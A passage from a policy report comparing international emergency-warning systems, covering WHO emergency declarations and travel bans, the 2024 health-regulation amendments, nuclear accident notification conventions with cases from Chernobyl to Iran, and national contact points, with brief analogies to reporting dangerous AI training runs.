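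Countries much closer to the outbreak also restricted travel. Rwanda refused entry to foreigners who had been in Congo in the previous 30 days, The Express Tribune (2026) reported. According to Al Jazeera's *Ebola outbreak* (2026), Uganda suspended direct flights and stopped buses and boats from Congo for four weeks but let freight through, and Congo suspended flights to and from Bunia.

The Stocking panel found that in 2014 nearly a quarter of the WHO's members had imposed travel bans or other measures that went beyond its advice. A week after the COVID-19 declaration, the WHO knew of 72 countries with travel restrictions, but only about a third had officially reported them. So governments often disregard both the WHO's advice and their duty to explain why they depart from it.

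The WHO overstates its case when it writes that such restrictions "have no basis in science". Chinazzi and colleagues (2020) estimated that the travel quarantine of Wuhan reduced the number of cases reaching other countries by nearly 80 per cent until mid-February. They found that wider restrictions on travel to and from mainland China had only a modest effect unless combined with measures that reduced transmission. According to Völkerrechtsblog, studies generally find that restrictions delay an epidemic instead of preventing it. A delay still helps a government that uses it to expand testing and add hospital beds. The WHO credits Uganda's success in 2026 to early detection, contact tracing and isolation, but Uganda had also closed much of its border to passengers, so the case doesn't show whether restrictions work.

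A stronger objection is that travel bans punish countries for reporting outbreaks. Tedros warned in May that the bans could discourage transparency (The Express Tribune's *World Health Organisation chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola* (2026)). After South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, dozens of countries stopped flights from southern Africa within days, and the South African government complained that it was being punished for good science. A health minister who saw this would have a reason to wait for more test results before notifying the WHO of an outbreak.

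There is little direct evidence that governments have hidden outbreaks for this reason, because they would be unlikely to admit it. There is better evidence that the same fear has slowed the WHO. It was among WHO staff's concerns in June 2014. In June 2019, when the committee advised for the third time against declaring an emergency in eastern Congo, its acting chair told reporters that there was nothing to gain from a declaration and potentially a lot to lose. In 2026, by contrast, Congo and Uganda announced their outbreaks within a day of confirming them, and Tedros thanked both for their frankness, but the bans still followed.

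The same problem would arise with AI. A government that reported a dangerous training run on its territory could expect foreign pressure to shut down much of its AI industry, and keeping quiet might delay that pressure.

### Money and vaccines

A declaration does not release money by itself. It gives donors a reason to act and officials a document to show their finance ministries, and the results have varied widely. A week after the July 2019 declaration over the Ebola outbreak in eastern Congo, the World Bank announced up to $300 million for the response. But in 2016 the US Congress took almost eight months after the Zika declaration to approve $1.1 billion, and the emergency ended less than two months later.

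Vaccination depends even more on what already exists. Ebola vaccination in eastern Congo began in August 2018, nearly a year before the declaration, because an experimental vaccine had already proved effective in West Africa. An approved mpox vaccine existed in 2024, but central Africa had almost none of it. The first large shipment, of about 99,000 doses, reached Kinshasa three weeks after the declaration. In this case the declaration probably did speed up delivery, although African health officials had been asking for doses for months.

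In 2026 no vaccine was available. A WHO (2026) advisory group met twice in May to assess the candidates. Xinhua reported that in November the committee was still calling for faster trials of vaccines and treatments. The European Union gave €15 million and flew in 100 tonnes of supplies, and Germany pledged about €160 million in wider development aid to Congo and Uganda over two years. Völkerrechtsblog nonetheless describes a widening gap between needs and resources. It attributes part of the late detection to earlier American aid cuts, which put thousands of community health workers out of work. Those workers might have noticed the first deaths, and emergency money in May could not replace them in time.

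### Did countries' capacity scores predict how they would cope?

The regulations require every country to build core capacities, such as laboratories, disease surveillance and emergency plans, and governments score their own progress each year. Some also invite outside experts to evaluate their progress. COVID-19 was the first severe test of these scores in almost every country at once.

The Clark and Johnson Sirleaf panel found that existing measures of preparedness had not predicted how well countries did, and thought these measures gave too little weight to political leadership, public trust and the ability to adapt quickly. The best-known failure was the Global Health Security Index, which is compiled by independent researchers and ranked the United States first and Britain second in 2019. A study of 177 countries by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022) likewise found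 no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection or fatality rates. People's trust in their government and in one another better predicted low infection rates.

This does not show that laboratories and plans are useless. Rich countries with high scores on the Global Health Security Index tend to have a larger share of older people, who were more likely to die of COVID-19, and they also counted their deaths more completely. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) adjusted for both and found that countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality. Some of these researchers worked for an organisation that helps to produce the index, but the adjustments are reasonable, and the earlier comparisons were too simple.

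Self-reported scores also can't show whether a prime minister will use a country's plan, laboratory and emergency centre in the first week of an emergency, even if the ministry truthfully reports having them. Similarly, a checklist for halt readiness could establish that a government had the power to stop training runs, but not that it would be willing to use that power on an ambiguous warning.

### The 2024 amendments

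COVID-19 led governments to start two negotiations, one to amend the regulations and the other to write a separate pandemic treaty (Berman, 2024, *The New IHR Amendments 2024*). Members adopted the amendments in June 2024. The amendments took effect in September 2025 for the countries that accepted them, which do not include the United States.

Some of the changes respond directly to the outbreak in Wuhan. Annex 2 now lists clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown cause among the events that officials must assess using its questions. If a country refuses the WHO's help in assessing a serious risk, the WHO "should" now share the information it has with other countries. The wording was previously "may". The WHO still can't enter the country to collect information itself.

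Other changes concern fairness between rich and poor countries. The WHO must now work to remove barriers to vaccines, medicines and equipment during an emergency. A new financial mechanism is meant to help countries find money for their core capacities, but the text gives it no budget of its own. *Equity and Pandemic Preparedness* (2024), a paper from the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, welcomes these provisions but points out that the WHO has limited authority to act on them. A new committee of all member countries will oversee implementation, but it must be "non-punitive", so the amendments do little about governments that ignore the rules.

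The most visible change is a new top level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". To qualify, an event must be a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease. It must also meet, or be at high risk of meeting, each of three conditions: it has spread widely within several countries, it exceeds what their health systems can handle, and it causes substantial social or economic disruption. It must also require rapid international action involving whole governments and societies.

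### Would a graded alarm work better?

Critics of the old system complained that the Director-General could only declare a full emergency or none. A second level should in theory make early declarations easier, because a PHEIC no longer implies that another COVID-19 is coming. Tedros used this distinction in May 2026, when he declared the Ebola outbreak a PHEIC but said it was not a pandemic emergency. The committee rated the global risk as low, and Health Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak is a deadly regional threat* described the declaration as the WHO's second-highest level of alert.

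But the critics had mostly asked for an alert level below the PHEIC. Both the Stocking panel and the committee of January 2020 wanted a way to warn governments before the case for an emergency was clear. Negotiators discussed such a level, an "early action alert", but dropped it. The level they added instead is higher than a PHEIC, so it does not help a Director-General who is hesitating to declare one.

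The new level also adds no duties of its own, since anything the amended regulations require in a pandemic emergency they also require in any other PHEIC. The separate Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members adopted in May 2025, is meant to reserve a share of vaccine production for the WHO to distribute in a pandemic emergency. That provision depends on an annex that countries still had to negotiate when they adopted the agreement.

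In 2009 the WHO used a graded alarm for influenza, with six phases based on how far a new virus had spread. It moved H1N1 to the top phase that June, which triggered some governments' vaccine contracts. The disease was mild for most people, and critics accused the WHO of causing needless alarm and expense. Having several levels did not prevent the dispute, because the public assumed the scale measured danger rather than geographical spread.

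The Ebola epidemic of 2026 shows a similar gap. The WHO's alert level was the same in November, when there were more than 11,000 confirmed cases, as in May, when there were ten. According to the WHO, the Director-General decided again in August that the epidemic did not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency. That decision may well have been correct, since nearly all the cases were in one country, but it left him with no formal way to signal that the epidemic had become far worse.

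A lower alarm level would make it easier to warn early only if other governments reacted to it more calmly. The first test of the new scale is discouraging, since the United States and Canada imposed their bans in response to an alarm that was explicitly below the highest level.

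## Have countries used the nuclear accident conventions when accidents happened?

Governments have requested help under the Assistance Convention since the year it took effect, mostly after accidents with medical or industrial radiation sources. But there is no well-documented case of a government warning others under the compulsory part of the Notification Convention. Japan supplied information about the 2011 Fukushima accident under a voluntary reporting clause. The head of the IAEA cannot declare an emergency as the WHO's Director-General can, so both treaties depend on the affected country to come forward.

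### Two treaties in five months

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected abnormally high radiation. The Soviet government acknowledged an accident only after Sweden pressed it, and then played it down. It did not give a full account until 25 August, according to the blog The Option Space.

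No general treaty had obliged the Soviet Union to warn anyone about the Chernobyl explosion. The IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents and on mutual assistance in 1984 and 1985. In the summer of 1986, government experts turned them into two draft treaties in about four weeks. States adopted both at a special session that ended on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

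The Option Space attributes this speed largely to the IAEA, which already had nuclear experts, lawyers who could draft treaties, and the Soviet Union as a member. It contrasts Chernobyl with the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which released very little radiation and led to reforms in the United States but no treaty. The comparison is limited because Chernobyl did far more harm abroad.

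Countries also agreed on the treaties quickly because the treaties required little of them. The Notification Convention needed the consent of only three states, so it came into force on 27 October 1986. The Soviet Union joined that December. Neither treaty set safety rules for reactors. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Principles and Practice of International Nuclear Law* (2022) reports that in May 1986 the IAEA's head, Hans Blix, told its board that governments had to remain responsible for nuclear safety because "they alone can legislate". A binding convention on reactor safety followed only in 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's performance rather than on inspections and sanctions.

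### Which accidents must a country report?

The text, in the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), makes reporting compulsory when an accident meets three conditions:

1. It involves a type of facility or activity on the treaty's list.
2. Radioactive material escapes or is likely to escape.
3. The material has crossed a border or may do so, and could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state.

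The list covers any nuclear reactor "wherever located", including those on submarines and warships. It also includes plants that make or reprocess nuclear fuel, radioactive waste, the transport of fuel and waste, radioactive sources used in medicine, industry and research, and nuclear batteries in spacecraft. Nuclear weapons are not on the list. Article 3 allows countries to report other accidents, including those with weapons, but doesn't require it. The five recognised nuclear powers made a political promise in 1986 to report weapons accidents anyway, but the treaty does not enforce it.

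The third condition is the hardest to apply, because the treaty gives no radiation dose or quantity of material that counts as significant. Suppose a fire breaks out at a reprocessing plant 300 kilometres from a border while the wind is blowing inland. The words "may" and "could" favour an early warning, since the wind might turn. But a government that trusts its weather forecast can conclude that it has no duty to warn its neighbours. It must decide in the first hours, when it knows least about the accident and has most reason to hope it is minor. A treaty duty to report dangerous AI training runs would have the same weakness if the host government decided whether a run endangered anyone else.

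Once the duty applies, the country must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and any states that the release may affect what happened, when and where. It must then promptly supply whatever it knows about:

- the cause of the accident and how it may develop
- the amount and composition of the release, and the height it reached
- weather conditions and radiation measurements
- the measures it is taking to protect people outside the site

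Unlike the International Health Regulations, the treaty sets no deadline in hours. Neighbours can ask for more information, and the country must respond promptly "as far as is reasonably practicable". The IAEA passes on what it receives, but the treaty gives it no power to investigate an accident that a country hasn't reported. If a dispute lasts a year, either side can take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless one of them opted out of those procedures when it joined.

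Under a little-known clause, a country without nuclear activities can ask the IAEA to study how to set up a radiation monitoring system if it borders a nuclear country that has not joined the treaty. The clause is meant for cases where the neighbour would not warn others of an accident.

### Help comes only on request

The Assistance Convention took effect on 26 February 1987 and has 131 parties, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* page. It applies even if an accident's effects don't cross a border. A country can ask for help with any nuclear accident or radiological emergency, including one that began elsewhere.

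A country requesting help says what it needs, either to other governments directly or through the IAEA. Each government it asks may refuse or charge, but must promptly decide whether it can help and on what terms. The requesting country stays in charge of the work on its own territory. According to the IAEA's *International assistance* page, if the request goes through the IAEA, the agency's emergency centre gives initial advice and may send a fact-finding team before arranging further help. The agency can also offer help before anyone asks, which it calls an offer of "good offices", but it can't send a team uninvited.

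### Few formal uses, thousands of recorded events

Brazil was the first country to invoke the Assistance Convention. In September 1987, scavengers in Goiânia took a caesium source from an abandoned radiotherapy clinic and broke it open. Four people died, and about 250 were contaminated. Later requests also followed accidents that did not involve reactors. Georgia asked for help after woodcutters found abandoned heat sources containing radioactive strontium in 2001, and Panama asked after a radiotherapy clinic gave patients overdoses.

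The exact number of times countries have formally used the Assistance Convention is hard to establish because the IAEA's annual figures count the missions it sends. The IAEA (2011) explains that it runs its emergency system whether or not a country invokes either convention. A country can therefore receive a team of experts without formally using the Assistance Convention.

Informal activity is far greater. Between 2005 and 2019 the agency's emergency centre recorded and assessed 3,065 events, according to the IAEA's *IEC Incident and Emergency Centre* (2020). It exchanged information with governments about only 486 of them, or 16 per cent. The IAEA's *Incident and Emergency Preparedness and Response*, a chapter of its annual report, gives the figures for 2020:

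| Step | Number in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Events recorded | 177 |
| Events involving contact with governments | 54 |
| Offers of good offices | 1 |
| Assistance missions | 1 |

The one mission went to Lebanon after the explosion in the port of Beirut. The Lebanese authorities had already found normal radiation levels and wanted independent confirmation to reassure the public. The mission provided that confirmation more than a month after the blast.

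The large number of recorded events is weak evidence of how the treaties work in a serious accident. The centre learned of some events from earthquake alerts or news reports, and its count includes events in which it only suspected radiation. The annual total was lowest, at 105, in 2011, the year of the Fukushima accident.

### Fukushima: help and information outside the main duties

The earthquake that led to the Fukushima accident struck at 05:46 Universal Time on 11 March 2011. The IAEA reached Japan's nuclear regulator 95 minutes later and offered help within another half-hour. At 08:45 a message from the regulator mentioned only the Onagawa nuclear plant. An hour later a second message also named Fukushima Daiichi. By then, the IAEA had asked weather centres to model a possible release from that plant, according to its timeline.

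The agency put its emergency centre on full alert that morning and kept it there until 3 May. Staff worked in shifts around the clock, checking Japanese reports and passing them to other governments. More than 200 people took part over about 1,300 hours, according to Kaiser's IAEA article *Ceaseless vigilance*.

Important information still arrived late. After reactor 1 exploded on 12 March, the agency took about three hours to send other governments an update. Two days later, it confirmed the explosion at reactor 3 within 45 minutes. But its twice-daily status reports did not cover radiation levels until 16 March. On 17 March the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, flew to Tokyo, partly to press for timely official information. Prime Minister Naoto Kan promised improvements, and the agency stationed liaison officers in Tokyo to improve communication with the regulator.

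By early June Japan had supplied more than 950 of the roughly 1,100 documents on the IAEA's restricted emergency website, but other governments often lacked help interpreting the information. Japan rated the accident 4 on the seven-point international scale on 12 March, raised it to 5 on 18 March and did not raise it to 7, the maximum, until 12 April. At that time the IAEA had no mandate to say what it thought the figures meant or how the accident might develop. Elena Buglova, who led its emergency centre, told Kaiser that the agency should ideally have received that mandate well before the accident.

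Governments therefore made their own forecasts. On 16 March the United States advised its citizens within 80 kilometres of the plant to leave, while Japan was evacuating people within 20 kilometres. In April the plant's operator released about 10,000 tonnes of mildly radioactive water into the sea to make room for more radioactive water, and South Korea complained that Japan had not warned it.

According to a footnote in the IAEA's report, Japan provided information "in accordance with Article 3", the voluntary clause, and did not invoke the Assistance Convention. The report gives no reason. Article 2, which contains the duty to notify, would have been the better fit. Japan could argue that the plant stood on the Pacific coast, far from other countries, and that the traces later measured abroad were harmless. But Article 2 also covers a release that "may" cross a border and "could" matter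 there. Nobody could rule that out in the first days, when three reactors were overheating and the state of the spent fuel was uncertain.

It is hard to say what a formal request under the Assistance Convention would have changed. Twenty-two countries and the European Commission offered help through the IAEA. On 15 March Japan asked the agency to send experts in environmental monitoring and the health effects of radiation. The next day the agency forwarded Japan's request for robots and remote-controlled vehicles to the United States and France. The agency later sent radiation monitoring teams and specialists in food safety, marine monitoring and reactors. Japan received much of the help the convention is meant to provide, but the standing network of experts built to support the treaty was not used.

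### Reforms that left the treaties alone

In September 2011 IAEA members unanimously endorsed an action plan on nuclear safety. It gave the agency a role it had lacked, which was to analyse an accident and forecast its possible consequences. A new manual in June 2012 set target times for first warnings and follow-up reports, according to a later IAEA review of emergency preparedness. The manual also supports voluntary reports of events too small to require notification under the treaty. The agency promoted a common format for radiation data because incompatible formats had slowed analysis in 2011. It also expanded its assistance network to include advice on damaged nuclear plants.

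These changes directly addressed many of the complaints, but they are not binding treaty duties. The Option Space points out that Fukushima had the same top rating as Chernobyl yet produced only a non-binding plan. To amend the Notification Convention, a majority of its parties would have to call a conference and two-thirds would have to approve the change, which would then bind only the countries that accepted it. The plan instead called for parties to look for ways to apply the existing text more effectively.

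The agency's new forecasting role also depends on information from the country that had the accident. Better modelling can improve forecasts based on incomplete data, but it cannot replace measurements that a government has withheld.

### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

In early October 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive material found in used nuclear fuel. The amounts were too small to endanger people there. Reactor accidents release a mixture of radioactive substances, so a release of almost nothing but ruthenium pointed to a plant that processes fuel or makes radioactive sources. The IAEA asked European governments whether anything on their territory could explain the cloud, and none said yes.

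French government scientists traced the probable origin of the ruthenium to an area between the Volga and the Urals. They estimated that an accident of that size in France would have required measures to protect people within a few kilometres of the site. Russia's weather service then confirmed that it had measured very high ruthenium levels near Mayak, a nuclear complex in the southern Urals. The state nuclear company, Rosatom, denied that there had been an accident at Mayak, and Russian officials suggested that a satellite might have burned up in the atmosphere. Masson and colleagues (2019) compiled more than 1,300 measurements and concluded that Mayak was the most likely source.

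Even if they are right, Russia did not necessarily break the treaty. A fuel processing plant is on the treaty's list and the material crossed borders, but the levels measured in Europe were harmless, so Russia could argue that the release never had radiological significance for another state. Whoever was responsible could not have been certain of that on the first day, though, and an immediate voluntary report would have saved other governments weeks of investigation. Those governments knew about the release only because air filters had caught it, and there is no closely equivalent way to detect a secret AI training run.

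### Nyonoksa, 2019

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a Russian navy test site near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least five Rosatom specialists. The defence ministry said radiation was normal, but Russia's weather service later reported that radiation in the nearby city of Severodvinsk had briefly risen to as much as 16 times the usual level. Within days at least four Russian stations stopped sending data to the international network that monitors nuclear tests. Russian officials said sharing the data was voluntary.

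Whether the Notification Convention covered the explosion depends on the design of the device, which Russia keeps secret. Rosatom described an "isotope power source" for a liquid-fuelled engine. The convention lists such sources when they power spacecraft, but not when they power missiles. American officials said the accident happened while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile called Burevestnik, which carries a small reactor. The convention covers any reactor, wherever it is.

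Either way, Russia could argue that the release was too small to matter abroad, and it is not known to have notified anyone under the treaty. Nyonoksa shows that when reporting of weapons accidents is voluntary, other countries cannot easily check whether an exemption applies, because the relevant facts are military secrets.

### Attacks on nuclear sites in Ukraine and Iran

The Notification Convention applies to "any accident" and does not specify whether that includes deliberate attacks. But Kaiser notes that the IAEA's emergency centre has a mandate to respond whether the cause is a natural disaster, a safety failure or malice.

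Russian forces occupied the Chernobyl site in February 2022 and the Zaporizhzhya plant, Europe's largest, the following month. Ukraine's regulator reported to the IAEA from the start, and by 16 September 2025 the IAEA had issued 314 updates, according to the Counter-IED Report's *From Preparedness to Resilience*, which reprints several of them. IAEA head Rafael Grossi said in 2022 that the agency had done this work within the framework of the two conventions.

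The Early Notification Convention does not settle which state must give warning of an accident at an occupied nuclear plant. The duty falls on the state whose facility has the accident, or which has jurisdiction or control over the facility's operator. Ukraine owns the Zaporizhzhya nuclear plant, Russia controls it, and both are parties to the convention. After a serious radioactive release, each could say that the other had to give the warning, or both could issue conflicting warnings.

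The attacks have also created dangers that fall short of the treaty's test. By 3 October 2025 Zaporizhzhya had relied on emergency generators for ten days, and Grossi was discussing with both governments how to restore outside power. Even reactors that have shut down can eventually overheat without electricity for cooling. But no release had happened, and while the generators worked it was debatable whether one was "likely". Earlier, in February 2025, a drone pierced the shelter over Chernobyl's destroyed reactor, but radiation levels outside did not rise.

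Iran's reporting has varied. When Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, the Iranian regulator told the IAEA that radiation outside the sites had not risen. After new attacks began on 28 February 2026, the agency's emergency centre at first got no reply from the regulator, the IAEA (2026) reported. Instruments in neighbouring countries showed no increase in radiation, and the Bushehr power plant showed no signs of damage, according to Kraev (2026).

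The agency's inspectors had stopped all field verification in Iran that February, so it had fewer ways to check conditions for itself. The first days of March showed how much the system relies on someone answering the agency. The silence might have meant a policy of secrecy, damaged communications or an empty office, and the agency would not have been able to tell which from Vienna. In June its experts were on standby to travel to the region if an accident happened, according to the IAEA (2026).

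### Are accidents rare, or do governments avoid the formal route?

The total is low in large part because serious accidents are rare. Only Chernobyl and Fukushima have reached the top of the international scale, and they happened 25 years apart. The IAEA did not need to contact governments about most of the events it recorded, and probably few of the others threatened another country. Countries with large nuclear programmes also have their own experts and equipment, so they need the Assistance Convention less than Lebanon or Georgia does.

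But rarity can't explain what governments did when serious accidents happened. Japan used the voluntary clause for the worst reactor accident since Chernobyl, no country admitted to releasing the ruthenium, and Russia said little about Nyonoksa. The pattern of who comes forward also suggests that governments avoid using the conventions when doing so could hurt them. Ukraine has reported constantly about dangers it blames on Russia, and Lebanon asked for a mission that was likely to bring good news. A government whose own plant or weapon has failed has more to lose, because notifying other countries under Article 2 would concede that the accident might harm them. That could encourage compensation claims, bans on its food exports and questions about secret work.

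There is little direct evidence of such motives. Nyonoksa is the clearest example of secrecy, though the treaty may not have required a report. The ruthenium case depends on the release having come from Russia, which Russia denies. Japan is the weakest example, because it sent the IAEA hundreds of messages and admitted IAEA experts. If Japan hoped to protect its exports by using Article 3, it failed, since dozens of countries restricted Japanese food anyway.

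Both explanations also depend on the government knowing about the accident. In 1998 a Spanish steelworks melted a caesium source hidden in scrap metal, and the authorities did not learn of it for more than a week. In November 2011 Czech officials told the IAEA about traces of radioactive iodine in the air. Six days after the agency made this public, Hungary identified the probable source as a Budapest institute that had been releasing iodine since September.

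On balance, the conventions have seldom been formally used because serious accidents are rare, but reluctance to use them better explains how governments behaved in the few serious cases. The second judgement rests on only a handful of events, two of them linked to secretive Russian nuclear sites. Since 1986, radiation measurements taken in other countries, as at Forsmark, have been a more dependable safeguard than the conventions.

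## Do round-the-clock national contact points work?

Almost every country has offices that should answer an emergency message at any hour. These offices can fail because nobody answers, or because the person who answers isn't allowed to report what the country knows. Unanswered messages look common in the nuclear system, where fewer than half of contact points confirmed test messages in 2024. In the health system, officials complain more often about lacking authority, and the known delays in real emergencies rarely happened because nobody answered.

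### What a contact point has to do

A round-the-clock contact point needs someone awake or on call at all times, including nights and public holidays. That person must check that a message is genuine, for example by logging in to a restricted website or calling the sender back on a number already on file, and then find an official who can act on it. The office also has to reply, even if it can only confirm receipt and promise more later.

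Whether a contact point can be reached at any hour depends mostly on money. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, which is more than four full-time jobs, not counting cover for illness and holidays. It is cheaper to give an official a duty telephone, or to use a control room that is already open at night, such as a civil protection centre. But control room staff may know little about viruses or reactors, so they need clear instructions on whom to call.

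Checking a message depends on an accurate list of contacts. The IAEA shares its list with governments and relevant international organisations but not with the public, to keep the lines free for emergencies, so outsiders cannot test the numbers. The WHO requires countries to confirm their contact details every year, and a 2012 article, *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*, described countries as increasingly diligent about doing so.

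### Three versions of the office

Under the International Health Regulations (IHR), each country has a National Focal Point, which must be a centre, not one person. It notifies the WHO of dangerous events, answers its questions and passes its advice to other ministries. The 2024 amendments added a National IHR Authority, which coordinates how the country carries out the regulations. A government can give both roles to one office or divide them between two.

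In the nuclear system, a national warning point receives alerts at any hour, and a competent authority, often the nuclear regulator, judges what they mean and speaks for the government. The Notification Convention requires the contact points and the IAEA's own desk to be available continuously. Governments exchange reports through the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE), a restricted website that the IAEA launched in 2011. Only officially nominated users can post there.

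The IAEA also runs a separate system for radiation measurements, through which 51 countries regularly shared data in 2024. Routine sharing partly avoids the problem of authority, because neighbours can see a rise in radiation before anyone decides to send a warning. A government can still cut off the data, as Russia appears to have done with its test-ban monitoring stations after the Nyonoksa explosion.

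Each IEA member must have a national emergency sharing organisation (NESO) to help carry out the agency's decisions, according to *NESO Secretariat*, a page from EBV, Germany's oil stockholding body. In Australia, the National Oil Supplies Emergency Committee plays this role, according to the Australian Institute of Petroleum's *Oil Supply Emergencies and the IEA Response System* (2017).

Night cover matters less for oil because the treaty's main steps allow 48 hours each, so a call missed overnight would do little harm. The agency's head activated the 1991 release plan after only a day of telephone calls, but governments were expecting those calls, so this is weak evidence of how they would handle an unexpected one.

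### From a local report to other governments

Suppose a district hospital finds a cluster of unexplained deaths. Local and regional health officials must pass the report upwards immediately. If it reaches the national ministry at 9 a.m. on Monday, officials there have until 9 a.m. on Wednesday to assess it. If they take the full 48 hours and decide that the event is notifiable, the focal point has until 9 a.m. on Thursday to notify the WHO through a contact point at one of its regional offices.

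A country can meet every deadline and still take three days to tell the WHO about a report that has already reached the capital. The WHO must then send other governments the information they need to protect themselves, in confidence and as soon as possible. It does this through a secure website that focal points in every country can read. Each focal point still has to alert its own ministries, hospitals and border officials.

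Suppose instruments at a nuclear plant detect a release at 2 a.m. National rules determine how fast the operator must call the regulator. The competent authority decides whether the release meets the treaty's conditions. If it does, the country must notify the IAEA and any states at risk "forthwith", and it can reach those states directly or through the agency. The IAEA's emergency centre forwards the notification through USIE and other channels, such as email and fax. In each receiving country, the warning point alerts the competent authority, which advises the government.

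| Step | Health | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Local staff report the event | Immediately | Set by national rules |
| National officials assess it | 48 hours | No limit in the treaty |
| The country notifies the international agency | 24 hours after assessment | "Forthwith" |
| The agency informs other governments | As soon as possible | "Forthwith" |
| The country answers a question about the event | 24 hours for a first reply | "Promptly", as far as practicable |

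The nuclear wording requires faster reporting but is harder to enforce. Anyone who knows the dates can tell whether a health ministry took longer than 24 hours, while a government that took six hours to report a nuclear accident could argue that it had acted "forthwith".

### How often does nobody answer?

The best measurements of whether contact points respond come from the nuclear system. The IAEA reported that 42 per cent of emergency contact points confirmed a test message through USIE or another channel in its 2024 communication tests, down from 51 per cent in 2023. It did not publish response times or explain why the others failed to confirm, saying only that it was still working with contact points to keep the channels effective.

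This is a poor result for offices whose main duty is to be reachable, but the share of countries that would miss a real warning may be lower than 58 per cent. Some officials may have read the message without confirming it. In a real emergency the agency could also contact the regulator directly, as it did after the 2011 earthquake.

Many countries also have more than one contact point. If a country has two, and each has an independent 42 per cent chance of confirming, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.58², or about 66 per cent, so about a third of such countries would still not confirm. The second contact point adds nothing if both messages go to the same unstaffed office.

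Attendance at exercises looks better. The IAEA says that participation remains high in most of its smaller exercises, but it shares the schedules in advance to encourage countries to take part. High attendance therefore does not show that countries would respond to an unannounced alert at night.

For health, the main evidence is a survey that researchers carried out for the WHO in October and November 2019, weeks before the first reports from Wuhan. *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* (Packer, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) covers replies from 121 of the 196 focal points. Just over 10 per cent said their country had no system to keep them accessible at all times for urgent messages, and about 17 per cent lacked adequate information technology. But 79 per cent strongly believed they could send the WHO an urgent message about an event, and only 4 per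 cent didn't know how to reach their regional contact at the WHO.

These answers probably understate the problem. The offices assessed themselves, and an office with too few staff to answer the telephone is also less likely to complete a 56-question survey. Seventy-five focal points did not reply, despite several reminders. Ignoring a voluntary questionnaire is much less serious than ignoring an alert, but nobody knows how many of them would have responded in an emergency.

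Staffing is a weakness even where the line works. *National focal points and implementation of the International Health Regulations* (Wilson, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) combines the survey with 25 interviews. Officials described understaffed offices and frequent turnover, and half of the offices surveyed had no plan for training staff. Some officials also found the WHO's guidance less useful for chemical and radiation emergencies, which the regulations cover as well as disease.

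### Waiting for permission

More than 35 per cent of focal points told Packer and colleagues that officials in other ministries or agencies had to approve a notification before it went to the WHO. When asked what affected how promptly they notified, 41 per cent cited their own lack of authority, and the same share cited political challenges. Nearly 10 per cent had no access to the ministries and decision-makers they needed. Only 55 per cent thought that most or all of the relevant ministries knew how and when to contact them.

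In this survey, problems of authority were roughly two to four times as common as problems of reachability or equipment. The comparison is approximate because some offices probably had both kinds of problem, and because a rule requiring clearance from another ministry causes little delay if that ministry answers in ten minutes.

The regulations give focal points 24 hours to notify the WHO after deciding that an event is notifiable, but the reported speeds suggest that delay is normal. When asked how long they usually took, 69 per cent of focal points chose 24 to 48 hours and 28 per cent chose 48 to 72. Some offices that report within a day may have chosen the first range because it was the closest, but those that chose the second put themselves at least a day over the limit.

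Officials also worried about what would happen after they reported. Just over half said concern about how the WHO would use their information affected the timing of notifications. Forty per cent mentioned damage to their country's image, and 33 per cent tourism or trade. Yet only 5 per cent said they had ever decided not to notify the WHO of a potential emergency. Most of their reasons were technical, such as an outbreak with no risk of spreading abroad, but one official wrote "maybe fear of its impact". Wilson and colleagues found no evidence of intentional non-compliance, though few officials would admit to it in a study commissioned by the WHO.

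There is a case for requiring focal points to consult other departments before they notify the WHO. According to Wilson and colleagues, those departments check the accuracy of the information and assess the harm that a notification could do. A false alarm can cost a country a season's tourism revenue, and even an accurate report can quickly lead to restrictions, as the travel bans of May 2026 show. But the ministries that would bear those losses have a reason to delay, and many of their officials don't know the regulations. If the focal point notified the WHO first and consulted them afterwards, they could still give their views without delaying the warning. A confidential notification commits the country to very little, and the government can correct it later.

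Governments could settle this before an emergency through a law or a written agreement between ministries. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the WHO collect examples of such laws and agreements and report how well they work. They warn that the WHO would have to respect national sovereignty, since the obstacles are within each government.

The National IHR Authority may help if governments give the role to someone senior enough to overrule a reluctant ministry. Under the amended regulations, governments must also adjust their laws or administrative arrangements as appropriate. But the regulations contain no provision letting a focal point notify the WHO without clearance, so the Authority could become another office that must approve notifications. The survey predates the amendments, which had been in force for little more than a year by late 2026.

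### Where real warnings got stuck

In the best-documented emergencies, national contact points could usually be reached. China answered the WHO's question about Wuhan, though late. The IAEA was in contact with Japan's regulator from the first morning of the Fukushima accident but struggled to get timely information. Its questions about the 2017 ruthenium cloud were answered, but with denials.

These may not all have been failures of authority. Japan's regulator may have been overwhelmed by three overheating reactors. Whoever released the ruthenium may also have hidden it from the national contact point. The public record rarely shows whether a duty officer wanted to report and was refused permission, or had nothing to report.

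Iran's initial silence in March 2026 is the clearest candidate for a failure of the line, though it may have been deliberate.

A good contact point can do little about delays that occur before it is used. In the 2026 Ebola outbreak, laboratory confirmation came 19 days after the first suspected patient fell ill, and even a perfect contact point would have saved hours at most.

The nuclear tests and the health survey therefore measure different weaknesses, and neither gives a general failure rate for contact points. In health, lack of authority to report appears to be a more common problem than an unreachable contact point, and it fits more of the serious cases. The nuclear tests reveal many unanswered messages but don't measure authority, because an official can confirm a test without a minister's permission. A contact point for dangerous AI training runs could pass the same test every month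 and still have to wait for approval before sending a real warning.

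## Can experts be sent quickly from standing rosters?

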